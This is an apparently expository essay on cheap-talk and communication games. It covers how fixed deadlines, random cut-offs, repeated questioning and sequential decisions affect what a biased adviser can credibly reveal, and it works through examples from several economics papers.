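The conversation starts with a belief of 0.4 and a payoff of 2, which is not one of the endings. It then runs as follows, with even odds at every step:

1. A message moves the belief to 0.2, which is ending A, or to 0.6.
2. In the second case, a lottery moves the payoff to 1, which is ending B, or to 3.
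3. If the payoff is 3, a message moves the belief to 0.8, which is ending C, or back to 0.4.
4. If the belief is 0.4, a lottery moves the payoff to 4, which is ending D, or back to 2. The conversation is then where it started, and they begin again.

Half of the remaining conversations end at each step. The average length is two steps, and only about one conversation in a thousand lasts longer than ten.

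Suppose both sides know that the talk must stop after a thousand steps. Each step changes either the belief or the payoff, but not both, so the last step must lead to two endings that share one or the other. No two endings in the table share either, so the last step is useless and the parties must have reached an ending before it. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the first, so the conversation can't start. A limit of a thousand steps therefore rules out the conversation just as a limit of one would, even though without a limit it would almost never have lasted that long.

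This reasoning assumes that both parties calculate perfectly, which people do not do. If two parties ignored the deadline until they reached it, they would have only a tiny chance of reaching it, and before the talk starts neither could expect to gain much by departing from the scheme. The result shows a limit on what perfectly calculating parties can sustain, but it is weaker evidence that an interview with a generous time limit would fail.

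A known last round can also undermine threats. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, ask when a group can replace a trusted mediator by talking among themselves. Such talk can stay honest because the others would punish anyone who cheated. They prove that, with three parties, some mediated equilibria can't be reproduced in any bounded number of rounds, even where an unbounded conversation would be short on average. If the number of rounds is bounded, the punishment must at some point stop deterring cheating. They note that this contradicts an earlier scheme by Ben-Porath, which used a bounded number of rounds. With four or more parties who act separately and rationally, a bounded number is enough.

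Whether a limit matters in a particular game thus depends on whether the set of possible outcomes eventually stops growing as we add rounds. Krishna (2004) shows in *Extended Conversations in Sender-Receiver Games* that it does stop if the game has finitely many states and actions and satisfies a geometric condition, which he relates to a property called bi-convexity. (He is not the Krishna of Krishna and Morgan.) A set of belief–payoff pairs is bi-convex if, whenever two of its points share a belief or a payoff, it also contains every point between them. One more step of talk adds nothing to such a set. The four endings above form a bi-convex set because no two of them share a belief or a payoff, yet unlimited talk reaches points outside it.

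Under Krishna's condition, a long enough limit leaves every equilibrium payoff achievable. An algorithm can then compute the set of payoffs, and talk that is certain to end can achieve as much as talk that might go on forever. Krishna argues that if one of these conclusions fails in some game, the others probably fail too. The theorem doesn't cover the grocer's problem because it has infinitely many states, and the lowest achievable loss in that problem keeps falling with every round. But the grocer loses only a negligible amount under any limit of two or more rounds, whereas Forges's applicant may lose a great deal however long the limit is.

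### When both sides have something to reveal

So far, only the adviser has had private information. *Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (Mao, Paes Leme and Wang, 2021) studies a seller who knows her cost and a buyer who knows how much he values the good. After they talk, the seller names a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses. Each side can prove what it says, for instance by showing a rival supplier's quote, and can commit to a rule about when to reveal information, so their messages are not cheap talk. Honesty is therefore not an issue, but each side still has to decide how much to reveal.

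In one example, the seller's cost is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The buyer values the good at 6 with probability 1/3 and at 3 otherwise. A sale is always worthwhile, and the combined gain would average 3 if they always traded. Without any talk, a seller with a cost of 2 asks for 6 and loses the buyer who would pay only 3, which lowers the average combined gain to 8/3.

If there is time for only one message, the buyer should send it, because the seller will act on it. But when the seller's cost is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the buyer reveals too little. He would rather keep the chance of a low price from a seller with a cost of 0, even though a seller with a cost of 2 then sometimes asks too much. The combined gain is 35/12, just short of 3.

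With two rounds, the seller speaks first. If her cost is 0, she proves it with probability 1/2. In every other case she reveals nothing. If she proves it, the buyer can stay silent, since she will ask for 3 anyway. If she doesn't, he believes that her cost is 2 with probability 2/3, and he gains by revealing more. If he values the good at 6, he proves it with probability 1/3. When he offers no proof, the seller believes that he values it at 6 with probability 1/4. A seller with a cost of 2 then expects a profit of 1 whether she asks for 6 or for 3, and she asks for 3. They always trade, so the combined gain reaches 3.

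Mao and colleagues prove that two rounds are enough whenever the buyer has only two possible values, however many possible costs the seller has. With three possible values, two rounds may not be enough. In their second example, the buyer values the good at 3, 6 or 12 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is 2 with probability 1/5 and 0 otherwise. The efficient combined gain is 6.60.

| Rounds | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Combined gain | Share of the efficient gain |
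|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 | 1.60 | 5.47 (82/15) | 83% |
| 1 | 3.87 | 2.40 | 6.27 (94/15) | 95% |
| 2 | 4.13 | 2.40 | 6.53 (98/15) | 99% |

This example needs at least three rounds. The proof uses a general theorem from the paper, which states that further rounds in this kind of trade stop being useful only once the outcome is efficient. Mao and colleagues conjecture that a finite number of rounds is always enough when there are finitely many possible costs and values.

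Even here, the parties lose only 1 per cent of what they could gain if they are limited to two rounds, and 5 per cent if they are limited to one. The buyer receives the whole improvement from the first round and the seller receives the whole improvement from the second, so only the seller would be worse off without the second round.

### When no number of rounds helps

A deadline does no harm if the adviser's messages would be worthless even without one. Suppose the wholesaler sells strawberries only in one standard load, and the representative earns the same commission on every load. The grocer either buys the load or doesn't, and the representative wants her to buy it regardless of the figure he has seen.

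In any conversation, the adviser could behave as if he had seen a different figure. In equilibrium, the probability P that the buyer buys must therefore be the same for every figure, or he would act as if he had seen whichever figure made a sale most likely. If the load brings her a profit of u(θ) when the state is θ, her expected profit is P times the average of u(θ). She could do at least as well without talking to him, by always buying if the average is positive and never buying if it is negative. The argument holds for any number of rounds, with or without lotteries.

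In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) draw a similar conclusion about two groups on the brink of conflict. A member of one group can send a free reassurance to a member of the other before both choose whether to attack. Peaceful and hostile senders both want the other side to hold back, the hostile ones so that they can strike first. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov claim that no finite number of free messages in either direction can convey anything, because every sender prefers whichever conversation makes the other side more likely to hold back.

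Their argument is less secure than the one about the load of strawberries, because both sides act after the talk. A peaceful sender gains from finding out in advance whether the other side will attack, whereas a hostile sender attacks regardless. The two types of sender may therefore disagree about a lottery that settles the matter beforehand, even if they agree about everything else, and the proof doesn't cover such lotteries. A remark in the same paper also suggests that a reply from the receiver could make free messages informative, which is hard to reconcile with the claim.

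Extra rounds can also be useless because a single exchange has already achieved everything the parties could agree on. In *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, Heller and Kuzmics (2021) study people who want to coordinate but have private preferences about how, such as two pedestrians walking toward each other who must both pass on the left or both on the right. They look for communication-proof equilibria, in which a further chance to talk would not let the parties move together to an equilibrium that is better for them. In these equilibria, each person reveals only which side they prefer, and not how strongly. If both prefer the same side, they choose it, and if they don't, they still coordinate on one side. One simultaneous exchange is enough for this, and Heller and Kuzmics prove that allowing more rounds changes nothing.

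Their requirement is stricter than ordinary equilibrium, and it bears on the doubt about whether the grocer and the representative would stop talking when a lottery required it. In the two-round scheme with a bias of 1/4, both would do better on average if they kept talking. But a representative who has seen 5 crates has just got almost exactly the order he wants, so he doesn't want to reopen the conversation, although refusing to answer might reveal what he saw.

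## When the conversation may be cut off, and when a deadline helps

When the representative calls from a train, the call may drop, so neither side knows which message will be the last, as they would with a fixed number of rounds. Amitai (1996) studies such conversations in *Cheap-Talk with Random Stopping*. After each round, the talk continues with probability λ and ends for good with probability 1 − λ. When the talk ends, the decision-maker acts on what she believes at that point.

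In each round, the adviser and the decision-maker send messages simultaneously, and she also chooses the action she will take if the conversation is cut off. She hears his message only if the conversation continues, so she has no information if the cutoff comes in the first round and only his first message if it comes in the second. Both sides know λ, and there are finitely many states, actions and messages.

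If the conversation may be cut off, an adviser who reveals what he knows in stages has to consider what the decision maker would do after each stage. He might gain by answering her first question falsely and hoping that she never gets to ask the next one. If the conversation is certain to finish, she never acts on a partial answer, so it doesn't matter whom such an action would favour.

### Half an answer

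Amitai's main example has five states. State 1 has probability 1/2, and the other four have probability 1/8 each. The table shows six of the decision-maker's ten actions, with the adviser's payoff first.

| State | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −4 | 1, −9 | 1, −9 | −1, −9 | −1, −9 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 0 | −1, 1 | 0, −4 |
| 3 | −1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 0 | 0, −4 |
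| 4 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, 1 | 0, −4 |
| 5 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | −1, 0 | 0, −4 |

Each of the remaining actions, A to D, is a bet on one of states 2 to 5. The decision-maker gets 2 if she bets on the right state, but the adviser loses 20 in any of those four states, so he never wants to name the exact state. In state 1, each of these actions gives him 1 and her −9.

If she has no information, her best choices are E and J, and both give her −1.5 on average. A conversation in three steps gives her 1 for certain:

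1. The adviser says whether the state is 1. If he says it is, she chooses J.
2. If he says it isn't, she tosses a coin and announces the result.
3. On heads, he tells her whether the state is one of 2 and 3 or one of 4 and 5, and she chooses G or F. On tails, he tells her whether it is one of 2 and 4 or one of 3 and 5, and she chooses I or H.

The adviser gets 1 on heads and −1 on tails, so his average is 0, the same as he gets from J, and he gains nothing by lying in the first step. He also gains nothing by lying in the last step, because he gets the same from F as from G, and the same from H as from I. The decision-maker can toss the coin on her own, since she gets 1 either way. But the adviser has to answer the first question before he sees the coin, because if he already knew it was heads, he would deny that the state was 1 even when it was.

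Suppose the conversation is cut off just after he has told her that the state isn't 1. She chooses E, which gives the adviser −1 if he told the truth and 1 if he lied. In state 1 he should therefore deny it, since he gets 0 on average if the conversation finishes and 1 if it doesn't. In the other states he should claim that the state is 1, because with J he avoids the risk of −1. Both lies benefit him at any positive risk of a cut-off, because honesty gave him no advantage even without that risk.

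Amitai proves that no other conversation would help her, whatever the vocabulary and however small the risk. Suppose some message made state 1 more likely than before. She would then choose J, and the adviser would get 0. If the state is 1, he must be indifferent between this message and one that makes state 1 less likely, so he expects 0 after that one too. In the other states he can't expect more than 0, because no action pays him more there than in state 1, and he can't expect less, because he could have sent the message that leads to J. So he expects 0 in every state still possible. That rules out actions A to E, which pay him strictly more in state 1 than in the others. J is no longer her best choice, so she is left with F to I. She needs an action ready immediately in case the line fails, and each of these four is worth choosing only if she has narrowed the state down to the right pair.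 From then on she would keep choosing it, and the adviser would get 1 or −1, not 0.

With a random cut-off, the decision-maker gets −1.5 in every equilibrium. A fixed deadline of three rounds would let her keep the full payoff of 1. Two rounds would also be enough, because she can toss the coin while the adviser is giving his first answer.

The drop from 1 to −1.5 is sudden, and it depends on an adviser who acts on arbitrarily small advantages. If the line fails in one round out of a thousand, lying in state 1 gains him only about 0.002. If he doesn't lie for so small a gain, she gets almost 1. The example also depends on how she breaks a tie. Once she knows that the state is 4 or 5, she does equally well with C, D, E and F, but the conversation works only if she chooses F. Amitai's theorem proves that a small risk of interruption can destroy all the value of a conversation, but we can't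 tell from this one example how often that happens.

### The grocer's scheme on a bad line

The grocer's two-round scheme is much less fragile. With a bias of 0.1, the representative first says whether she can sell at least 20 crates, and a lottery then stops the talk with probability 4/9. Suppose the line also has a 10 per cent chance of failing in each round. They can reduce the lottery's chance of stopping the talk to about 38 per cent, so that the lottery and the line together still stop it with probability 4/9. If the representative's first answer gets through, he faces the same odds as before, so he stays honest.

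The grocer still loses something, because one time in ten she doesn't hear his first answer and has to order fifty crates. Her expected loss is 0.1 × 0.0833 + 0.9 × 0.0300, or 0.0353, compared with 0.0361 for the one-message equilibrium on the same line. The scheme can compensate in this way for any risk of failure up to 4/9. At exactly 4/9 they don't need a lottery, so the grocer no longer has to resist asking again after a draw that should end the conversation.

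The three-round scheme of Chen and colleagues leaves less room for the line to fail. At a bias of 1/4, its second lottery ends the conversation with a probability of only 0.6 per cent, so its thresholds no longer hold if the line fails more often than that. This hardly matters to the grocer, since the third round was worth almost nothing to her.

The two cases differ in what the decision-maker does after hearing only part of the answer. If the representative overstates low sales and the line fails, the grocer orders far more than the representative wants, so the representative is worse off for having lied. In Amitai's example, the adviser gains from an interruption if he has lied and loses from it if he has told the truth. The probability of an interruption is therefore not enough to judge how much harm it will do.

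### Answering in one message

The danger of getting only half an answer disappears if the adviser can say everything at once. Amitai shows this with three equally likely states. The decision-maker can bet on a single state, which gives her 10 if she is right and −10 if she is wrong, or choose one of three hedges, each of which gives her 9 in two of the states and 0 in the third. The adviser gets 1 if the decision-maker chooses a hedge that gives her 0, and gets 0 otherwise. Without information, the decision-maker hedges and gets 6 on average.

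If the adviser has three words, he can name the state in the first round. He has no reason to lie, because every bet gives him 0. The decision-maker gets 10 if the message arrives and 6 if it doesn't, so her expected payoff is

6(1 − λ) + 10λ = 6 + 4λ

Amitai gives her payoff as 10 − 4λ. By his own definitions this can't be right, since her payoff would fall as the line became more reliable. The formula would be correct if λ were the probability of stopping, so he may have mixed up the two probabilities. If the line survives nine rounds out of ten, she gets 9.6, not 6.4. The error doesn't affect his theorem, which requires only that her payoff be higher than 6.

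With only two words, the adviser would need two rounds. Suppose he first tells her whether the state is 3, and then, if it isn't, whether it is 1 or 2. If he sees state 3 and denies it, and the line fails before his next answer, she will hedge between states 1 and 2, and he will get a payoff of 1. With λ = 0.9, this happens with probability 0.09. If the line holds, he loses nothing by lying, so he lies.

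Subtler two-word codes fail too. The proof uses a product, a × (p − 1/3), where p is the decision-maker's probability for state 3 and a is what the adviser expects to get in that state. As in the conversations that Aumann and Hart describe, each step changes only one of her belief and his expected payoff, so the average of the product doesn't change. The product is never positive when the talk ends. If p is above 1/3, she never chooses the hedge that misses state 3, so a is 0. Otherwise p − 1/3 is negative or zero, and a is never negative. Since the average doesn't change, the product can't have been positive earlier either. So as soon as her probability for state 3 rises above 1/3, the adviser expects to get nothing in that state.

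Amitai shows that, whichever code they use for the first informative message, one of the two words makes some state less likely and leads to a hedge that misses it. In that state, the adviser gets at least λ(1 − λ) by saying that word and nothing by saying the other, so he would always say it. But then hearing it could not make that state less likely. So no code works, and she gets 6.

Without a cut-off, two words would be enough for 10, and Aumann and Hart prove that a larger vocabulary never adds anything in unlimited talk if only one side is informed. Amitai's companion paper, *Cheap-Talk with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* (1996), shows that when both sides are informed, for any number n, some games have outcomes that the parties can reach only if they have at least n messages to choose from. When the conversation may be cut off, vocabulary matters even with one informed side,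 because a richer message can replace several rounds.

### What an interruption can add

Amitai also asks whether a random cut-off could ever help. If both sides speak at once, it adds no outcomes that unlimited talk doesn't already make possible. After each round they can hold a jointly controlled lottery with probability 1 − λ of stopping, and treat anything said after a stop as babble.

The cut-off can serve as a lottery. The grocer and the representative, who have to meet at the shop or the depot, might agree to go to the shop if the line fails in the first round and to the depot if it fails later. If the line fails with probability 1/2 in each round, they are equally likely to meet at either place, and each side has an expected payoff of 4. They don't need to send any messages. Amitai proves that when nobody has private information, two parties can reach every outcome of unlimited talk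 in this way as long as λ is at least 2/3.

The chance of being cut off matters most to people who take turns, since they can't run a jointly controlled lottery. Neither of them controls whether the line fails, so its failure gives them a fair random draw that they couldn't produce by conversation alone. When one side has private information, a possible interruption can make some outcomes possible and rule out others, as it does in a game Amitai constructs for people who take turns. His five-state example is part of this game because its three steps also work when the parties take turns.

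His result that a cut-off adds nothing to simultaneous talk also assumes that the decision-maker can stop listening when a lottery tells her to.

### A decision-maker who can't stop asking

Baliga and Sjöström (2006), in *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria*, study what happens if the decision-maker can't promise to ask only once. She can return with another question each day, without penalty. They call an equilibrium durable if she never has a reason to return and the adviser has no convincing objection to it.

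Baliga and Sjöström take their notion of a convincing statement from earlier work by Joseph Farrell. When the adviser says that the state belongs to some group, the decision-maker believes him if the states in which he would gain from being believed are exactly those in the group. They add that asking again doesn't change what she already believes, and that she ignores a later answer that contradicts it. They also check whether a further question would undermine the statement, starting with single states and working up to larger groups.

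In this example the three states are equally likely, and the adviser's payoff again comes first.

| State | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4, 5 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| b | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| c | 3, −3 | 3, −3 | 1, 3 | −1, −1 |

If there is time for only one message, the adviser can say whether the state is c. The decision-maker chooses C if it is and D if it isn't, and gets 11/3 (about 3.67) on average. In state c the adviser doesn't want to lie, because D would give him −1.

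But if she can ask again, she will. Once she has ruled out c, both do best if she learns which of the other two states it is, so she asks and he tells her. An adviser who sees c can foresee this. If he denies that the state is c and then says "a", he gets 3 instead of 1. She can therefore no longer believe the denial, so she chooses C in every state and gets 3, while the adviser's average falls from 1.67 to 1. Both would be better off if a deadline left time for only one message.

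The grocer has the same problem if the representative calls at four o'clock, because he expects her to ask how strong sales will be. If he calls at two minutes to five, she has no time to ask, so the one-message equilibrium holds.

Ordinary equilibrium analysis doesn't produce this result, because it allows the decision-maker to treat any second answer as babble. Baliga and Sjöström's stricter requirement has strong support in this example, because the two sides have no conflict left after she has ruled out c, and it is hard to imagine her refusing to listen. In the grocer's case, the two sides still disagree after the first answer, so it is less clear that she would have to continue.

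Baliga and Sjöström also describe a game in which further questions help. It has four states, and in three of them the adviser would rather be vague about which one it is. If the decision-maker accepts his vague answer but then asks again, he will narrow it down to two states, because this leads to an action he likes even more. He would like that action best in the fourth state, so he would give the vague answer there too, and she can no longer trust it. Fully honest answers remain credible even when she can ask again.

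The example doesn't quite work with the paper's payoffs. After the vague answer, the decision-maker is supposed to choose an action that gives her 1, but she could get 5/3 by betting on any one of the three states. It works if we raise her payoffs from the two vague actions by 1 in the states they are meant for. She then gets 5 when she can keep asking, compared with 2.75 in the vague equilibrium.

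They also argue that the adviser doesn't need several days to make a credible series of statements. He can say in one longer statement which group the state belongs to, that he would identify it within the group, and which state it is. But their advisers don't use lotteries, and the grocer's scheme needs one between the two answers.

### A deadline for two informed parties

In the models so far, waiting doesn't reduce payoffs. Damiano, Li and Suen (2011), in *Optimal deadlines for agreements*, assume that it does and ask how long a deadline should be. In one application, two members of a hiring committee each support a candidate in their own field. At most one candidate is strong, and each member knows only whether their own candidate is. At every moment, each member either insists or gives way, and if neither has given way by the deadline, they toss a coin.

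Suppose a strong candidate is worth 2 to both members and an ordinary one is worth 0. Each member gets an extra 1 if the committee hires in their field and loses 0.1 for each week of delay. The model requires the difference in quality to exceed the private benefit, so that both would choose the strong candidate if they shared what they knew. If neither candidate is strong, they would still disagree.

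A member with a strong candidate always insists. A member with an ordinary one has to guess whether the other candidate is ordinary too. With these payoffs, a member with an ordinary candidate gives way immediately if the probability that the other is also ordinary is below 1/2. Suppose that probability is 0.6. If the members have to decide immediately, both insist, and a strong candidate may lose the coin toss.

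With more time, a member with an ordinary candidate gives way at a random moment. Each week in which the other member insists makes it more likely that the other candidate is strong. Write γ for the probability that the other candidate is ordinary, κ for the weekly cost of delay and β for the private benefit. Damiano and colleagues show that

1 − γ(t) = (1 − γ(0)) e^(κt/β)

In the example, γ falls from 0.6 to 0.5 in 2.2 weeks.

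As the deadline approaches, the members stop giving way. If both give way at the last moment, they toss a coin, and each has an even chance of the private benefit. A member who gives way earlier loses it. When γ is 1/2, the chance of a coin toss is worth 0.25, enough to offset 2.5 weeks of waiting, so a member who expects to give way at the deadline stalls until then. If γ is still above 1/2 when the concessions stop, nobody gives way at the deadline either, and the members deadlock.

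The best deadline here is 4.7 weeks. This is 2.2 weeks for γ to fall to 1/2 and another 2.5 weeks of stalling, after which a member with an ordinary candidate gives way. In general, when a positive deadline is best, its length is

(β/κ) × [γ*/2 + ln((1 − γ*)/(1 − γ(0)))]

where γ* is the probability below which a member gives way immediately. The payoffs in the next table follow from their equations and are averages taken before the members know how strong their candidates are.

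| Deadline | Average payoff | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None allowed: decide now | 1.07 | Both insist, then toss a coin |
| 1 week | 0.97 | Both insist for a week, then toss a coin |
| 2.2 weeks | 1.09 | Gradual concessions, then a coin toss |
| 4.7 weeks | 1.33 | Gradual concessions, stalling, then agreement on any strong candidate |
| 9.2 weeks or more | 1.32 | Gradual concessions until somebody gives way |

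If the members could simply trust each other, they would average 1.64.

In this example, a deadline that is too short does far more harm than one that is too long. Shortening the deadline from the optimal 4.7 weeks to 2.2 lowers the average payoff by 0.24, whereas removing it lowers the payoff by only 0.01. A one-week deadline is worse than an immediate coin toss, because the members wait a week and learn nothing. Most of the benefit therefore comes from allowing time for concessions, and ending them at the right moment adds very little.

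A positive deadline is best only for intermediate levels of conflict. If γ starts below 1/2, a member with an ordinary candidate gives way at once, so delay has no benefit. If it starts above about 0.75, concessions come so slowly that the members do better to toss a coin immediately. Between these values, the best deadline is longer when the conflict is greater. Damiano and colleagues mention that Virginia requires couples to separate for a year before divorce if they are contesting the custody or support of a child, but for only six months if they aren't. The rule fits the model, though legislators may have had other reasons for it.

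Both sides lose time when one insists, so insisting is not cheap talk here, and a concession or a refusal is informative. Damiano, Li and Suen (2010) find the same thing in *Delay in Strategic Information Aggregation*, where the two sides vote in separate rounds. They share no information if they must decide immediately, but if they vote until they agree, they share all of it within finitely many rounds. When delay hurts them less, they are less willing to vote honestly and take longer to agree.

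A random deadline doesn't help the committee. Damiano and colleagues let the talks break down at a constant rate, with a coin toss deciding the outcome if they do. They find that the best rate is either zero or infinite, which means giving the members unlimited time or none. When the risk of breakdown is constant, the members can't tell which moment will be the last, so nobody waits until then to concede. The result doesn't cover a risk that changes over time or is concentrated at particular moments, and Damiano and colleagues expect that a concentrated risk could help.

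Agreements also bunch at the deadline when the parties bargain over a price. *Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information* (Fuchs and Skrzypacz, 2013) finds that trade happens gradually before the deadline and then in a burst when it arrives. The worse the consequences of failing to agree, the more trade there is and the larger the share that happens at the deadline.

The committee's deadline works only if the members can neither bring it forward nor extend it. After 2.2 weeks, both know that neither will give way for another 2.5 weeks, so both would rather move straight to the deadline. If they expect to do this, they will behave differently from the start. Damiano, Li and Suen (2021), in *Optimal delay in committees*, therefore put an upper limit on the delay that a committee can credibly impose after a disagreement. They find that repeated delays can still help, but that the best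 scheme doesn't impose the longest credible delay every time. Under that scheme, the members alternate between giving as much ground as they can and giving none. The grocer's deadline is more credible than the committee's, because the wholesaler closes the order book at five whether or not she and the representative have finished.

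## Decisions taken in steps before the deadline

So far the grocer has placed a single order, after she and the representative finish talking. Suppose instead that she has to place a separate order for each of the next six weekends, one every ten minutes, before the book closes at five. She can sell the same number of crates every weekend. The representative knows that number, can advise her before each order, and sees what she orders. She can't learn it from her own sales, because the first strawberries arrive after her last order.

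In *Dynamic Strategic Information Transmission*, Golosov, Skreta and colleagues (2013) study a model with T periods, in each of which the adviser sends a message and the decision-maker then acts. Each side's losses add up over all the periods. The state never changes, and the decision-maker doesn't find out how well she has done until the end, because otherwise she could work out the state from her first result. Golosov and colleagues prove that the adviser can end up revealing the state exactly, even though both sides know when the last period is. This is impossible when there is only one decision, however much the two sides talk beforehand.

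### Two orders and a short-sighted adviser

Their simplest example has two periods and an adviser who cares only about the next action. Take a representative who wants five crates more than the grocer can sell, so that b is 0.05, and who thinks only about the order she is about to place. Before the first order, he doesn't name the figure. He gives her a short list that contains it, which takes one of two forms:

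- Four figures: 12.5 − x, 37.5 + x, 50 + x and 100 − x, with x between 0 and 12.5. If x is 5, the list is 7.5, 42.5, 55 and 95.
- Two figures that add up to 100: 12.5 + x and 87.5 − x, with x between 0 and 25. If x is 7.5, the list is 20 and 80.

Together, the lists cover every figure from 0 to 100. The figures on each list average 50, so she orders 50 crates whichever list she hears. Since he cares only about the first order, he has no reason to give her the wrong list. Before the second order he tells her the figure, and she orders that many crates.

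He tells the truth at the second step because the figures on a list are far apart. If he sees 42.5 crates, he wants her to order 47.5. Telling the truth leaves her order 5 crates short of that, while claiming 55, the next figure on the list, would put it 7.5 over. In general, an adviser gains by claiming a higher state only if it is less than 2b above the true one. The closest figures on any list are 1/8 apart, so the scheme works if b is below 1/16. Golosov and colleagues call such a list a separable group, meaning a set of states far enough apart that an adviser who sees any one of them would rather report it than claim another.

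### How many orders it takes to pay

The grocer learns the truth only after her first order, so she orders fifty crates, as she would without any advice, and takes the full loss of 1/12, or 0.0833. She loses nothing on later orders. Alternatively, she could take the best single message at the start and act on it every time. With b = 0.05, her loss would then be about 0.0159 per order, which adds up to 0.0796 over five orders and 0.0956 over six. Waiting for the truth therefore gives a smaller total loss if she places six or more orders.

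This comparison assumes that the six orders count equally, that all figures are equally likely, and that the representative says nothing new after his first message. The last assumption is hard to defend, because if he cares only about the next order, he would be willing to refine his message each time. The grocer can ask him to split the interval containing the figure in two whenever it is longer than 4b, or 20 crates, just as she could at the start. The table gives her total loss if he splits every interval he can before each new order.

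| Number of orders | One message, repeated | Message refined each time | List first, then the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 0.096 | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.159 | 0.041 | 0.083 |
| 32 | 0.510 | 0.085 | 0.083 |

Full revelation is better than refined messages only from the 32nd order onward. A deadline that leaves time for only six or ten orders would therefore rule it out in practice, although full revelation would still be an equilibrium.

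The size of the first order matters as much as the number of orders. If the grocer can make the first order small, she wastes less on it. With two orders, full revelation beats a repeated message if the first order is less than about 19 per cent of the total, and beats a refined message if it is less than about 9 per cent.

An unreliable line makes the scheme less attractive. If the call drops for good after the first order, the grocer is left with a list whose average is 50, so she keeps ordering 50. With ten orders to place, a 10 per cent chance of this is enough to cancel the advantage over a repeated message.

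### Why intervals are not enough

The refined messages never give the grocer the exact figure, because intervals of 20 crates or less can't be split any further. Her loss levels off at about 0.002 an order. Golosov and colleagues show more generally that if the adviser's messages only ever narrow the state down to an interval, he can't reveal everything, however many periods there are.

To see why, consider the last time the adviser splits an interval. The decision-maker has nothing more to learn after that, so she repeats the action that is best for her until the end. No promise or threat about later advice can make her do anything else. An adviser whose information lies on the border between the two parts compares two actions, each of which would last for all the remaining periods. The number of periods multiplies both sides equally, so it drops out. This leaves the condition for a single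 message, which allows only finitely many intervals, and only babbling when b is 1/4 or more.

Messages that narrow the interval in steps can still do better than one repeated message, even when the adviser cares equally about every action. Golosov and colleagues give a case with two periods and b = 1/12, or about eight crates. Before the first order, the representative says only whether the figure is below 25. If it isn't, he says before the second order whether it is below 46. The grocer's first order is worse than it would be after the best single message, but her second is better, and her total loss is 0.052 instead of 0.056. A finer final division isn't always better, though. In another of their examples, with b = 0.08, four final intervals leave both sides slightly worse off than three, because the adviser has to be vaguer at the start.

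When the adviser's bias is too large for him to credibly report which interval the truth lies in, he can first give the same report for both extremes and distinguish them later. In one example, a piano teacher wants parents to spend more on lessons than their child's talent justifies, with a bias of 0.256. If the child is average, the teacher says so. If the child is either hopeless or brilliant, he says "you have an interesting child", and reveals which only after the parents have decided on the first term's lessons and before they decide on the second's. The parents lose 0.144 over the two terms, compared with 0.167 if they ignored him.

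Krishna and Morgan achieved something close to this for large biases by using a lottery, but the teacher and the parents don't need one. Golosov and colleagues note that an adviser who counts both periods equally is indifferent between a sequence of two actions and an even chance of each. The first term's spending therefore affects his incentives in the same way as a lottery that stops the talk half the time. Because the parents actually spend the money, they don't have to pretend not to hear an answer.

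### What a patient adviser requires

The grocer's lists stop working if the representative gives any weight to the second order. Suppose again that he sees 42.5 crates. The correct list leads to orders of 50 and then 42.5. If he instead gives the list for 47.5, which also contains 2.5, 60 and 90, the first order is still 50, but the second is 47.5, which is exactly what he wants.

To stop him, the early orders must differ from list to list, so that a false list costs him something at once. Suppose the early order a(θ) stands for m periods and the true figure then determines the order for n periods. At the margin, he has no reason to exaggerate if

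m × a′(θ) × (a(θ) − θ − b) = n × b

where a′(θ) is the rate at which the early order changes with the state he claims. The right-hand side is his gain from exaggerating slightly, since each later order moves closer to his target. The left-hand side is his loss from an early order that moves further away from it. The early orders therefore have to be wrong even from his point of view, and the more truthful orders there are to follow, the more wrong they have to be. A distant deadline gives the grocer longer to use the truth but also makes the truth more expensive to obtain.

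She wouldn't place these early orders on her own. Golosov and colleagues have the adviser recommend them and threaten to give her no more useful information if she disobeys. As with the silence after a lottery, she may doubt that he would keep withholding information, since both would gain on average if he relented.

The full construction divides the states into four ranges, pairs each state with a distant partner, and changes the recommendation at least once before the true state is revealed. The early orders are extreme even with a bias of 1/61, or 1.6 crates. Under the formulas for seven periods, nearly all of them are between about 90 and 100 crates, however little the grocer can sell.

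With evenly spread sales, the grocer would refuse. One of the pairs is about 73 and 95 crates. The high partners fall in a much narrower range than the low ones, so she would think 73 twelve times as likely as 95. The representative still asks her to order about 95 for two periods. If she does, she expects to lose about 0.09 before she learns the truth, compared with about 0.02 if she ignores him and orders her best guess all seven times. The construction works only if the decision-maker thought the high partners much more likely from the start, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the grocer could learn everything from a patient adviser in some other way.

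The conditions for the various results are as follows.

| Adviser | Decision-maker | Bias | Her initial beliefs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the next action | Any degree of patience | Below 1/16 | All states equally likely | Two periods |
| Counts all periods equally | Counts all periods equally | At most 1/61 | A limited set | Long enough |
| Discounts the future | At least as patient as he is | At most 1/61 | The same limited set | Any, if she can change her action at any moment |
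| Discounts the future | Patient enough | Below 1/16 | Almost any | Long enough, if she can change her action at any moment |
| Counts all periods equally | Cares only about the last decision | Below 1/16 | Any | Long enough |

The third row is surprising. If the grocer could change her order at any moment, the scheme would fit into an hour or a minute, because only the proportions matter. But with a short deadline, she can't spread the losses from early mistakes over many good decisions. In the fourth row, her average loss approaches zero as the deadline moves further away and she becomes more patient, because an adviser who discounts the future needs only a modest incentive at the start. Golosov and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason to hire consultants for short periods.

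They don't claim that anyone talks like this. They wanted to find out whether a scheme of questions and incentives could get the whole truth out of a biased expert, and they had expected to prove that it couldn't.

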